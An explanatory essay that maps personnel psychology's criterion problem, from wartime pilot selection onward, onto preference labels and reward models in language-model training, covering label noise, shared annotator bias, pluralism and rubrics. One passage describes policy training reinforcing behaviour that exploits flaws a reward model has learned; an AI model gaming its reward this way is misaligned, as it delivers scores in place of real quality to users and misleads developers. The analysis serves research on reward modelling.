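# The criterion problem when reward models learn from human ratings

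## Criteria, performance ratings and reward models

In personnel psychology, a criterion is the standard of success used to judge a test, a person or a training course. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring test works compares applicants' scores with a later record of their job performance, most often a supervisor's rating. The criterion problem is that this record is a flawed measure of good work, because it is affected by things unrelated to performance and leaves out parts of performance.

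A similar difficulty arises in artificial intelligence. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on the judgements of people who read two answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and developers use its scores to train the language model. If the judgements are a flawed measure of a good answer, the reward model can learn the flaws too. Psychologists have worked on their version of the problem for about a century, and an episode from the Second World War illustrates it.

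### The aircrew programme

Between 1926 and 1935, candidates for US air cadet training needed two years of college and had to pass a strict physical examination. Some 61 percent of those admitted still failed the course, according to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991). That rate became intolerable in wartime, when the military needed many more pilots. In June 1940 the War Department planned to train 7,000 pilots, but by the autumn of 1941 the Army's programme called for 30,000 a year. The Army and the Navy brought in psychologists to build selection tests. The Army's battery combined written and apparatus tests of abilities such as mechanical comprehension, dial reading and muscular coordination. Each candidate received separate scores from 1 to 9, called stanines, for the jobs of pilot, navigator and bombardier.

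The psychologists judged their tests by how well they predicted completion of training, and by that standard the tests did very well. As a check, the Army set up a control group of 1,311 applicants who faced no aptitude requirement for entry to pilot training. Slightly more than 70 percent failed, including every man with the lowest stanine and 23.9 percent of those with the highest. *Stanines*, the Aviation Psychology Program's summary of its own work, gives a similar gradient for primary training, the first stage of flying, where 4 in 100 cadets failed at the top score and 77 in 100 at the bottom.

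But the services wanted pilots who could fight, and graduation was only a stand-in for that. Captain John Jenkins, who led the Navy's aviation psychologists, tried to measure combat performance itself. His team began interviewing combat pilots in the Pacific in 1943, and in the autumn of 1944 it started asking pilots in combat areas to write down names. A carrier pilot named two men, living or dead, on whom he would gladly fly wing (that is, fly in close support), and two whom he would not want flying wing on him. He also gave his reasons on a checklist the team had drawn up from interviews with more than 800 pilots. The 2,872 experienced pilots who took part named 4,325 men.

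Jenkins died before the work was finished, and a National Research Council committee completed the report, which appeared in 1950. The committee concluded that none of the tests built to forecast training results predicted the combat measures "to any marked degree". The Army had sent its own researchers overseas for the same purpose, 16 officers and 31 enlisted men according to Pronko's *Psychological research in the theatres of war* (1949). The committee reached the same conclusion about the Army's combat data, which included strike photographs, administrative actions and ratings of combat effectiveness.

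The tests were still useful. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, the Army programme's volume on method, pointed out that a man who fails flight training will never be a combat pilot, and the tests were good at predicting who would fail. The services had also turned away many low scorers before anyone reached the Pacific, which narrowed the spread of scores, and a narrower spread weakens any correlation. The nominations had faults too. Only 40 percent of the nominees drew more than one nomination, so for most of them the combat record rested on a single colleague's opinion, and pilots may just have named the men they liked. On a fair reading, the services had an excellent predictor of graduation but no good evidence that it predicted performance in combat.

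Psychologists call what one wants to measure, here effectiveness in combat, the *conceptual criterion*. Thorndike called it the ultimate criterion and warned that it is rarely available and usually has more than one part. A bombardier, for example, had to fire a gun as well as drop bombs. The *criterion measure* is what is recorded instead, here graduation or failure. *Relevance* is the overlap between the two. Success in flight training is fairly relevant, since combat pilots, like all pilots, must be able to handle an aircraft.

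*Contamination* is variation in the criterion measure that does not belong to the conceptual criterion. Thorndike's example was that primary flying schools applied different standards when they failed students, so a cadet's result depended partly on which school he attended. *Deficiency* is the part of the conceptual criterion that the measure leaves out, such as how a pilot behaves under fire. Together, the two faults can make a test look valid when it is not, because the researcher has only the flawed measure to check it against. Thorndike wrote that a vocabulary test, for example, might predict grades in gunnery school and still be useless for choosing combat gunners.

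### Four kinds of criterion bias

Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, complained that psychologists treated validation almost as the trade mark of their profession but gave little systematic thought to how to construct a criterion. They classified the ways a criterion measure can go wrong. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts their classification into four categories: deficiency, contamination, scale unit bias and distortion. All four have counterparts in preference labels, the records of which response an annotator preferred.

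Military training grades illustrate deficiency. They rest largely on written tests, and the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) warns that they may leave out tasks that require operating equipment. An annotator's label is similarly deficient if the annotator reads two computer programs and picks the clearer one without running either, because the label doesn't reflect whether the code works.

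SIOP illustrates contamination with a supervisor who learns that an employee had a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. If someone later uses the rating to validate the test, the two will agree partly because the supervisor knew the score. Similarly, an annotator contaminates a label if they know which of two responses came from the newer model and expect it to be better.

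Scale unit bias means that one step on a rating scale represents different amounts at different points on the scale. Suppose a supervisor gives 3 out of 5 for anything acceptable, 4 for good work, and 5 only to the best employee in a decade. The step from 4 to 5 then represents a much larger difference in performance than the step from 3 to 4, but averaging the ratings treats the two steps as equal. Preference labels have an extreme form of this problem. Lambert notes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one response at each end. Almost all developers reduce such judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on them, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

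A criterion is distorted when it combines the right elements with the wrong weights. A firm might base three quarters of a salesperson's score on new revenue and one quarter on keeping customers, even though its profits depend mostly on keeping them. An annotator has to weigh accuracy, tone, format, length and harmlessness in a single choice. If the annotator prefers an answer with a factual error because its tone is friendly, the label gives tone too much weight. This is distortion rather than contamination because tone is a legitimate part of quality.

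Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, takes from Brogden and Taylor the point that a bias in performance ratings changes which tests a researcher selects only if it correlates with the predictors. Suppose supervisors favour tall employees. If height and vocabulary are unrelated, this bias will do little harm to a researcher choosing among vocabulary tests, but a researcher who also measured height would find that it predicts the performance ratings. Reward models are closer to the second situation because they take in the whole text of a response. The model can use any irrelevant feature that sways annotators and is visible in the text as a predictor.

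### Why the problem lasted

Thorndike was already using the phrase "the criterion problem" in 1947, but the problem was older. Employment tests in the 1920s fairly consistently failed to predict which employees would do well, and one study of executives even found that intelligence scores correlated negatively with success. Psychologists responded mostly by working on the tests. Jenkins remarked in 1946 that the literature from 1920 to 1940 contained hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost nothing on the criteria they were supposed to predict. Thousands of articles on criteria appeared after 1950. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed the subject from 1917 onwards and observed that most, if not all, of the pioneers of industrial psychology had worked on it at some point.

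Neglect explains the problem only in the early decades. It has lasted because, as Gottfredson puts it, a researcher can check a test against a criterion, but there is generally no higher empirical standard against which to check the criterion. Someone has to argue, from a theory of the job, that graduation or a supervisor's rating is a good enough stand-in for what the organisation wants. Thorndike had said much the same: ultimate criteria are always chosen on rational grounds, sometimes after "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching". He thought a high correlation between two imperfect measures lent some support to both. When two measures disagree, though, it is often unclear which one is being tested.

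Stanley (1973), in *A Method for Developing a Criterion for Combat Performance of Naval Aviators*, found that the US Navy still selected pilots on their statistical chance of completing flight training, nearly three decades after the war. He also described an attempt to improve on this, in which researchers asked squadron commanders to rate F-4 fighter pilots on 17 items and report the pilots' accidents and other serious incidents. Pilots with better ratings tended to have fewer incidents, but the correlation was only −0.40, which suggests that flying well operationally and flying safely are partly different things. The Navy would still have to decide how much of each it wants, because neither measure can determine that.

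Supervisor ratings became the usual criterion outside the military because they are cheap, easy to collect and plausible to the client. The field concentrated on criteria "that are predictable rather than appropriate", in the words of the psychologist Rains Wallace, quoted by the National Research Council. Large attempts to build better criteria, such as the US military's Job Performance Measurement Project of the 1980s, have been rare.

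### Reliability, validity and construct validity

It is tempting to think that a criterion on which raters agree must be a good one. Agreement bears on *reliability*, which is the consistency of a measure. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement, reliability is a proportion:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

A reliability of 0.6 means that 60 percent of the variation in recorded scores reflects stable differences between the people rated, and the rest is measurement error. For ratings, researchers often estimate reliability by *interrater reliability*, the correlation between two raters' scores for the same people.

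*Validity* concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from a score. The term "true score" can mislead, because it means the average score a person would get over many repetitions of the same measurement, and that average includes any error that repeats. Two annotators who both favour a confident manner will often agree, which makes their labels reliable. To the extent that this shared preference produces the agreement, the labels measure how confident a response sounds.

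Thorndike considered systematic irrelevant variation a worse fault in a criterion than low reliability. Low reliability weakens every relationship a researcher looks for, but a larger sample can make up for it. Systematic irrelevant variation can create a stable relationship that has no bearing on the ultimate goal, and a larger sample only makes that false result look more secure. He called relevance "the absolutely fundamental requirement in a criterion" and high reliability merely convenient.

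*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic answer to how validity can be established without a trustworthy criterion. A construct is an attribute that a psychologist postulates but cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended attribute. Cronbach and Meehl held that psychologists must investigate it whenever they accept no criterion as entirely adequate to define the quality being measured. Otherwise they face the "infinite frustration" of checking each criterion against a more ultimate one.

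The method is to work out what should be true if the interpretation is right, and then check whether it is. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a tester tells them they have failed an examination. The test could be measuring proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Only the anxiety interpretation fits all of these results, and no single correlation serves as the criterion.

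A measure can therefore become more trusted than the criterion that first justified it. People first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. It proved more consistent than touch and fitted better with other physical regularities, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Cronbach and Meehl argued that early intelligence tests followed a similar path, with psychologists first checking the tests against teachers' judgements and later using the tests to question those judgements. A reward model trained on fallible labels could likewise end up a better measure of quality than the labels are. Showing this would require the sort of outside evidence that supported the thermometer, beyond a close fit to the original labels.

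### From preference label to policy

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is a three-step procedure that uses such labels to train a language model. Developers use it mainly for tasks that have no single correct answer. They can often reward the right result directly when the task is a mathematics problem or a program with tests. For the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply, Lambert explains, they rely on human preferences, partly because people can judge which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves.

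1. Developers collect preference labels. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, A and B, and records which is better.
2. They train a reward model on the labels. This is usually a language model that they have altered so that it returns a single number, r, for any response to a prompt.
3. They train the policy, the language model that people will actually use. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely.

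The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices, because annotators supply comparisons and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the gap x into that probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

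Developers train the reward model by working backwards from the choices annotators made, adjusting the model until those choices are as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 annotators in 100 preferred A, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B would be about 1. Real datasets seldom contain that many judgements of one pair, so the model has to learn from thousands of different pairs which features of the text go with being chosen. The formula does not distinguish features that make an answer good from features that only make annotators choose it.

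The correspondence with personnel selection is as follows.

| | Personnel selection | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual criterion | Total contribution at work | True quality of a response |
| Rater | Supervisor | Annotator |
| What the rater judges | Employee (the ratee) | Response |
| Criterion measure | Performance rating | Preference label |
| Predictor of the criterion measure | Selection test | Reward model |
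| Use of the predictor | The employer hires high scorers | The reward model becomes the criterion for the policy |

The two fields differ in the last row. The preference label is the criterion measure, and developers fit the reward model to predict it, much as the Army weighted its tests to predict graduation. Developers then use the reward model as the standard for judging the policy during training. The Army would have done the equivalent if it had stopped recording who graduated and trained its pilots to raise their stanines.

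Because of this double role, a common test of reward models does not show whether the labels are relevant. The test measures how accurately a reward model picks the response that annotators preferred in pairs it has not seen, which corresponds to the correlation between test and rating in personnel selection. High accuracy shows only that the model predicts the labels. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it stands in for the quality of the final policy, which depends on a score that stands in for what people want.

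Personnel psychologists also know that a measure can deteriorate once decisions depend on it, a problem Gottfredson calls susceptibility to compromise. Supervisors and employees may not worry about ratings that only researchers will see, but may game the same form when it is used to decide pay or promotion. She cites a 1983 finding that scores on one performance measure, collected once for research and once for appraisal, were sometimes uncorrelated. Something similar can happen with a reward model even if the policy has no motive to game it, because the training algorithm reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that exploits contamination the reward model has learned.

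## Four views of what preference labels measure

Suppose five annotators compare two answers to a user who asks whether to lend money to a brother. Three prefer the longer answer, which sets out the risks, and two prefer the shorter, warmer one. Most training methods record a win for the longer answer, just as they would if all five had chosen it. Whether this matters depends on what the two dissenting votes mean, and researchers disagree about that.

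Some researchers would first ask whether the five annotators had settled opinions and were all judging the same quality. Others assume that one answer is better, treat the minority votes as likely mistakes and correct for them statistically. Pluralists think the split reflects real differences in what people want from an answer like this, since some want warmth and others want the risks. Still others would replace overall verdicts with scores against something more definite, such as a checklist. A researcher can hold more than one of these views, but they lead to different conclusions about what developers should fix first. Each view has a counterpart in personnel psychology, where two supervisors often disagree about the same employee.

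### Validate first

Training usually rests on three assumptions: annotators have preferences about the responses, the labelling task captures those preferences, and combining the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Pluralists had already challenged the third assumption. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should find out whether the labels record preferences at all before debating how to combine them.

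The doubt comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people make different choices about a treatment when they are told its survival rate is 90 percent than when they are told its mortality rate is 10 percent.

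Ghafouri and colleagues apply these findings to annotation. Suppose one of the five annotators would choose the other answer if asked again next week. She may have no view, in which case her vote is a *non-attitude* and developers should discard it or give it less weight. She may care about both candour and warmth, and choose according to which is on her mind. Her vote is then a *constructed preference*, which carries some information, and developers should ask the question better. Or she may have misread the task, in which case her vote is a *measurement artifact* and developers should fix the task or screen annotators better. Only a *genuine preference*, which stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded, is fully suitable for training.

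Repeating a question, rewording it or swapping the order of the answers can expose much of this, but not all. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, but their labels will still measure different things. Detecting this difference requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understand the instructions.

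Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, would start earlier, by defining what is to be measured. They write about tests of AI systems rather than reward models, but a reward model is also an instrument for measuring an abstract quality. Their framework, adapted from political science, separates the broad idea people have in mind from an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. To measure how far a chatbot demeans social groups, for instance, researchers would first list the patterns of language that count, such as comparing a group to animals. Members of those groups could then object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". That omission would be a deficiency in the criterion, found before anyone labelled a response. If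 developers don't write an explicit definition, annotators have to supply their own.

Wallach and colleagues also respond to researchers who say they already check their instruments against labelled data. They argue that this check covers only one narrow kind of validity, and that labels can be in common use without anyone having validated them. Their argument is close to Thorndike's position that relevance matters more than reliability, and they cite Cronbach and Meehl directly.

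The case for validating labels first is strongest for value-laden questions. Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence of inconsistency in ratings of chatbot conversations and harmful prompts, but they accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They leave open whether screening labels this way produces a better reward model. Until someone shows that it does, a developer with a limited budget could reasonably buy more labels instead.

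### Model the noise

The argument for buying more labels is that random errors have no consistent direction. If half of all labels were coin tosses, an answer that careful annotators would choose 90 times in 100 would still be chosen 70 times in 100. The reward model would still score the right answer higher, though by a smaller margin.

In experiments, reward models have learned from preference labels that contained many random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels randomised scored 0.757 on one standard benchmark and 0.629 on another, where guessing gives about 0.5. With every label randomised, the scores fell to 0.532 and 0.452. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent of which differed from their noise-free versions. The results still followed the scaling trend that the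 paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that noisy labels require a larger sample for the errors to average out. The errors in both experiments were random, so the results do not cover mistakes that many annotators share.

Noise modellers have a second resource, which is information about who gave each label. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add one number per worker to the Bradley-Terry model:

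P(worker s prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β_s × (r(A) − r(B)))

The number β_s represents the worker's competence and runs from −1 to 1. If A's score exceeds B's by 1, a worker with a β of 1 chooses A about 73 percent of the time, as in the ordinary model. A β of 0.5 lowers this to 62 percent, and a worker with a β of 0 chooses at random. A worker with a β of −1 tends to choose the worse answer and picks A only 27 percent of the time.

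The algorithm does not need to be given the right answers. It estimates the scores from the labels, estimates each worker's competence from how well their choices fit the scores, and repeats the process with the improved estimates. A worker whose choices are unrelated to the emerging consensus gets a β near 0 and has little influence. One who consistently contradicts it gets a negative β, and the algorithm counts their choices in reverse. However, reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. That requires an outside assumption. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which weights each comparison instead of each worker, states explicitly that its method depends on most comparisons being reliable.

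Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. They estimate how often each annotator would report a win, a loss or a tie for each possible true preference. They then give more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Their formula gives a unanimous vote a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators a weight of 0.51.

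They tested this on 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, using methods that train the policy on labels without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the win rate of a model based on Llama 3 rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Most other results also improved, but a few fell, including a Qwen model's win rate on the same test, which dropped from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. A language model judges that test, so the gains show closer agreement with another imperfect judge.

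Noise models can also handle some biases. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, FactorBT, that estimates how far irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, sway each worker. But a researcher has to think of the feature and record it first. Ghafouri and colleagues object that an annotator who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may weakly prefer A, but could also have picked it that often because it usually came first. A model that treats all variation as noise around a preference will not distinguish these cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), itself about learning from noisy labels, warns that estimates of how true labels turn into recorded ones can be brittle in reward modelling.

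In personnel psychology, Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Chockalingam Viswesvaran are most closely associated with treating disagreement between raters as correctable error. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, combined earlier studies and found a mean interrater reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall performance. On the usual interpretation, another supervisor would share 52 percent of the variation in one supervisor's ratings. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014), in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, calculate that the shared portion rises to 68 percent for the average of two supervisors and 76 percent for three, because the views peculiar to each supervisor tend to cancel out.

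Shen and colleagues defend the focus on shared variance by pointing out that an organisation selects staff for its own benefit, not for one supervisor's. Psychologists disagree about how far this justifies statistical corrections. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) defend correlations between raters as an index of reliability in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, while Murphy and DeShon reject that use in *Progress in psychometrics*. Even if Schmidt and his colleagues are right, averaging ratings preserves any bias that supervisors share. The organisational argument also fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot has many users rather than one employer, and each user may care more about their own preferences than about what users have in common.

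### Represent the disagreement

On one view, annotators can disagree because their values legitimately differ, and in that case more labels will not bring them to a single answer. Ghafouri et al. trace this view to Gordon et al. (2022), Sorensen et al. (2024) and Siththaranjan et al. (2024). Remedies proposed in this literature include reward models tailored to individuals, reward models that predict a range of scores instead of one, and ways of making trade-offs between values visible.

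A single score does not distinguish divided annotators from undecided ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if 60 percent of annotators prefer the longer answer about the loan, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator were undecided and leaned 60 to 40 towards the longer answer, and collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate more precise. Giving everyone the longer answer does little harm if people are undecided, but if they are divided, it gives 40 percent of users an answer they like less every time.

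Pluralists can therefore object to some of the cleaning that noise modellers do. When Huang and colleagues applied their method, the share of comparisons classed as ties, which they exclude from training, rose from 12 to 29 percent. They saw the extra ties as ambiguous cases that would have impaired the model's training, but some may be pairs on which annotators' values differ.

Research on scale gives the pluralists some support. *WorldPM* (2025) reports on preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million examples from public forums. With more data and larger models, they became steadily better at spotting deceptive features in answers, and the larger ones also improved on questions with definite answers, but they showed no such trend on subjective preferences. This would be expected if subjective labels have no common target, although labels from a small number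 of judges could also be too noisy to reveal a trend.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, looked directly for a common target. They took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, all involving creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 78.8 percent of them, but two annotators who reviewed a sample of 50 judged both answers acceptable in over 92 percent. Reward models did much worse on these comparisons than on a standard benchmark, with the best of seven scoring 68.7 percent here and 84.1 percent on the benchmark.

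Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o propose reasons for preferring each answer, and found no clear separation between the reasons for preferring winning answers and those for preferring losing ones. For example, some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity. GPT-4o guessed these reasons and the users never stated their own, which weakens the evidence. Jia and colleagues propose instead a reward model that takes the user's criteria as an input, so it can score the same answer differently for different users. It picked the answer that fitted the stated criteria 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for GPT-4.1. This shows that a model can follow criteria it is given, but a developer would still have to learn what each user's criteria are.

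Personnel psychologists make a similar argument for *multisource ratings*, also called 360-degree ratings, in which supervisors, peers and subordinates all rate a manager. A subordinate may see the manager lose their temper in meetings that the supervisor never attends. The disagreement between the two raters then contains information about the manager, and averaging it away would make the criterion more deficient.

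*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which ratings from raters of the same type correlated at 0.40 on average, and ratings from raters of different types at 0.22. Hoffman and colleagues reanalysed data on 2,350 managers, along with data on another 22,420, and found large individual quirks but also an outlook that raters of the same type share. Other psychologists had concluded from the first dataset that two peers agree no more than a peer and a boss do, which would mean that nearly all differences between raters are individual quirks. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* (Lance, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) calls these shared outlooks "alternative, perhaps equally valid perspectives". They may not be equally valid, since subordinates, for example, might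 share a liking for lenient managers. *Disentangling the meaning of multisource performance rating source and dimension factors* notes that psychologists have reached no consensus on what the differences mean.

Employers know who is a supervisor and who is a subordinate, but a preference dataset may not identify its annotators. One of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used does not. Without such information, it is hard to tell whether annotators who agree share a perspective or a mistake.

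### Change the criterion

All of these approaches keep the annotator's overall verdict as the criterion. A more radical response replaces it. Lambert and Calandra (2023) observed in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models usually agreed with at most 60 to 75 percent of the human labels held back for testing. They also pointed to early systems that got their feedback from running code or from unit tests, small programs that check whether other programs work. Whether a program passes such a test does not depend on how confident its explanation sounds.

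*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how this idea has spread. *Verifiable rewards* come from checks of this kind. A *rubric* breaks quality into specific criteria, and a model scores a response on each. An *AI judge* is a language model that assesses responses in place of a human annotator. These methods appeal partly because human feedback is expensive and hard to collect on the scale that training now requires.

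Developers can't write a unit test for advice about lending money to a brother, but they could write a rubric that covers whether the answer mentions that he may not repay the loan and whether it considers how a refusal might affect the relationship. They would also have to specify how much each point counts, which addresses the problem of distortion because anyone can read the weights and challenge them. People who want to validate first also have reason to welcome rubrics, because writing one forces developers to define the quality they want.

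Critics reply that people still have to choose the tests, write the rubrics and decide whether a judge is any good. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to AI judges and expect human preferences to remain central in safety training and personalisation. AI judges also vary in performance, and Gehrmann found that general-purpose ones did worse than a model trained specifically to check whether summaries were faithful to their sources.

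Employers who distrust supervisors' ratings have comparable alternatives. In a *work sample*, an employee does part of the job under standard conditions. A *production record* counts output, such as sales or finished parts. Neither depends on a supervisor's general impression of the employee, but someone still has to decide which tasks to sample and what to count. Psychologists also use work samples as hiring tests, where they serve as predictors rather than criteria. Shen and colleagues reproduce a well-known table in which work samples have the highest validity of any hiring method.

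### Where the views part

The groups disagree on five questions. No group has explicitly addressed all five, so some of the answers in the table are inferred from a group's assumptions.

| Question | Validate first | Model the noise | Represent the disagreement | Change the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which errors average out? | Random lapses, but not effects of wording or differing ideas of "helpful" | Most of them, given enough labels; a model can correct many of the rest | Slips do, but differences in values are not errors | Too few to make overall verdicts a safe target for training |
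| How much variation belongs to the rater? | A lot, much of it unstable within the same person | A lot, but a few numbers per annotator can describe it | A lot, and it is stable and linked to what people value | A lot, which is a reason to rely less on raters |
| What do labels pick up besides quality? | Wording, order and private definitions | Carelessness, spam and biases that researchers can measure | The majority's tastes, presented as quality for everyone | Surface features that impress a reader |
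| What do labels miss? | Anything the developers failed to define | Little that more labels or better weights would not supply | The preferences of minorities | Facts that a reader cannot check, such as whether code runs |
| Do substitutes do better? | Only after someone has validated them too | Sometimes, as further imperfect evidence to combine with labels | On matters of fact; on matters of taste they conceal a choice of values | Yes, wherever people can check the outcome or write down the criteria |

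All four groups can accept that raters account for much of the variation, so its pattern is more informative than its size. If raters contradict themselves when they see the same pair again, the case for validating first becomes stronger. If they repeat their choices, and those who want brevity in one answer also want it in others, the pluralists have the better explanation. Disagreement that follows no pattern would favour the noise modellers. The answer may well differ between tasks. For example, raters may give stable, shared judgements of a factual summary but unstable or divided ones of personal advice.

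Noise modelling is the hardest of the four views to defend on the question of what labels miss. If none of the five annotators runs a piece of code, no weighting of their votes can reveal that it crashes. Whether a substitute for the labels would do better depends on what it is used for, and a fair comparison needs a measure of quality that was not trained on either.

Which errors average out matters most for the reward model itself. The greatest danger there is a mistake that annotators share, because it does not average out. Suppose four of five annotators favour whichever answer sounds more confident, and the fifth checks the facts. A model that estimates reliability from agreement will tend to give more weight to the four and less to the one who was right.

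## Which label errors average out and which are learned

An error in a preference label affects users only if the reward model learns it and training then pushes the policy towards responses that score higher because of it. Random mistakes mostly average out when the reward model is trained, but the model learns mistakes that annotators share, and policy training can then amplify them.

### Random mistakes

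Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each label has a chance e of coming out the wrong way round, perhaps because someone misclicked. A can then win a recorded comparison in two ways. Either the annotator prefers A and the label is right, or the annotator prefers B and the label is wrong:

recorded probability = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If each label has a probability e = 0.2 of being flipped, a true probability p = 0.9 that raters prefer response A is recorded as 0.74, and p = 0.6 is recorded as 0.56. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score gap of 2.20 and 0.74 to a gap of 1.05, so the reward model learns less than half of the true gap. It still scores A higher. The errors shrink the gaps without reversing the order as long as e is below one half, because the recorded probability is then above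 0.5 whenever p is.

Flips at this rate shrink the distance between p and 0.5 to 60 percent of its original size. For close pairs, developers therefore need about 2.8 times as many labels (1 ÷ 0.6²) to be equally sure which answer is better.

Gottfredson makes the same point about hiring. Given enough data, an employer would choose the same tests using an unreliable performance rating as using a reliable one, provided that both measure the same kind of performance. The unreliable rating lowers every test's weight by the same proportion, so the employer still selects the same applicants. Unreliability is a problem when an organisation uses the ratings directly to set pay or promotion, because it then rewards some people for measurement error.

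This result assumes that the error rate is the same for every pair. Annotators can judge tone at a glance, but they may need to look things up to judge accuracy. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, careful annotators would pick the more accurate one 90 percent of the time and the warmer one 80 percent of the time. If 35 percent of labels flip when the answers differ in accuracy and 5 percent flip when they differ in tone, the recorded labels favor the more accurate answer 62 percent of the time and the warmer answer 77 percent of the time. The corresponding score gap is 0.49 for accuracy, instead of the 2.20 that careful judgements would give, and 1.21 for tone, instead of 1.39.

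A reward model that adds up these gaps will score a warm answer with a mistake above a cold, correct one, although careful annotators would prefer the correct one. Careless errors distorted the criterion even though no annotator was biased towards warmth, and more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Now suppose that annotators respond to something besides quality. Let q(A) be the quality of answer A and b(A) the pull of an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Annotators choose according to the sum:

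P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([q(A) + b(A)] − [q(B) + b(B)])

The scores that reproduce these choices exactly are r = q + b, up to an additive constant. The labels give no way to separate the quality q from the bias b, so the reward model learns the bias as if it were quality.

When a shared bias leads annotators to prefer the worse response, collecting more labels makes the developer surer of the wrong answer, as Thorndike warned. If response A is better by 0.5, but B gains 0.8 because it sounds more confident, annotators will choose A with probability sigmoid(−0.3), or about 43 percent. With 100 labels, A still has about a 5 percent chance of winning a majority. With 1,000 labels, that chance is less than one in 100,000.

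Annotators can share a bias even if they work independently, and averaging their labels does not remove it, because independent errors cancel only if they centre on the right answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish a shift in annotators' average judgement from correlation between their errors. They suspect that people who label distressing material under pressure come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the average probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

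Correlation reduces the information in the labels. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in five groups of 200, perhaps one for each contractor, and 10 percent of the variation in their judgements lies between groups. A standard formula from survey research divides the sample size by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The expected shift is still three percentage points, but the developer can estimate it much less precisely. Hiring more people into the same five groups barely helps, since even 10,000 annotators would provide as much information as just under 50 independent ones.

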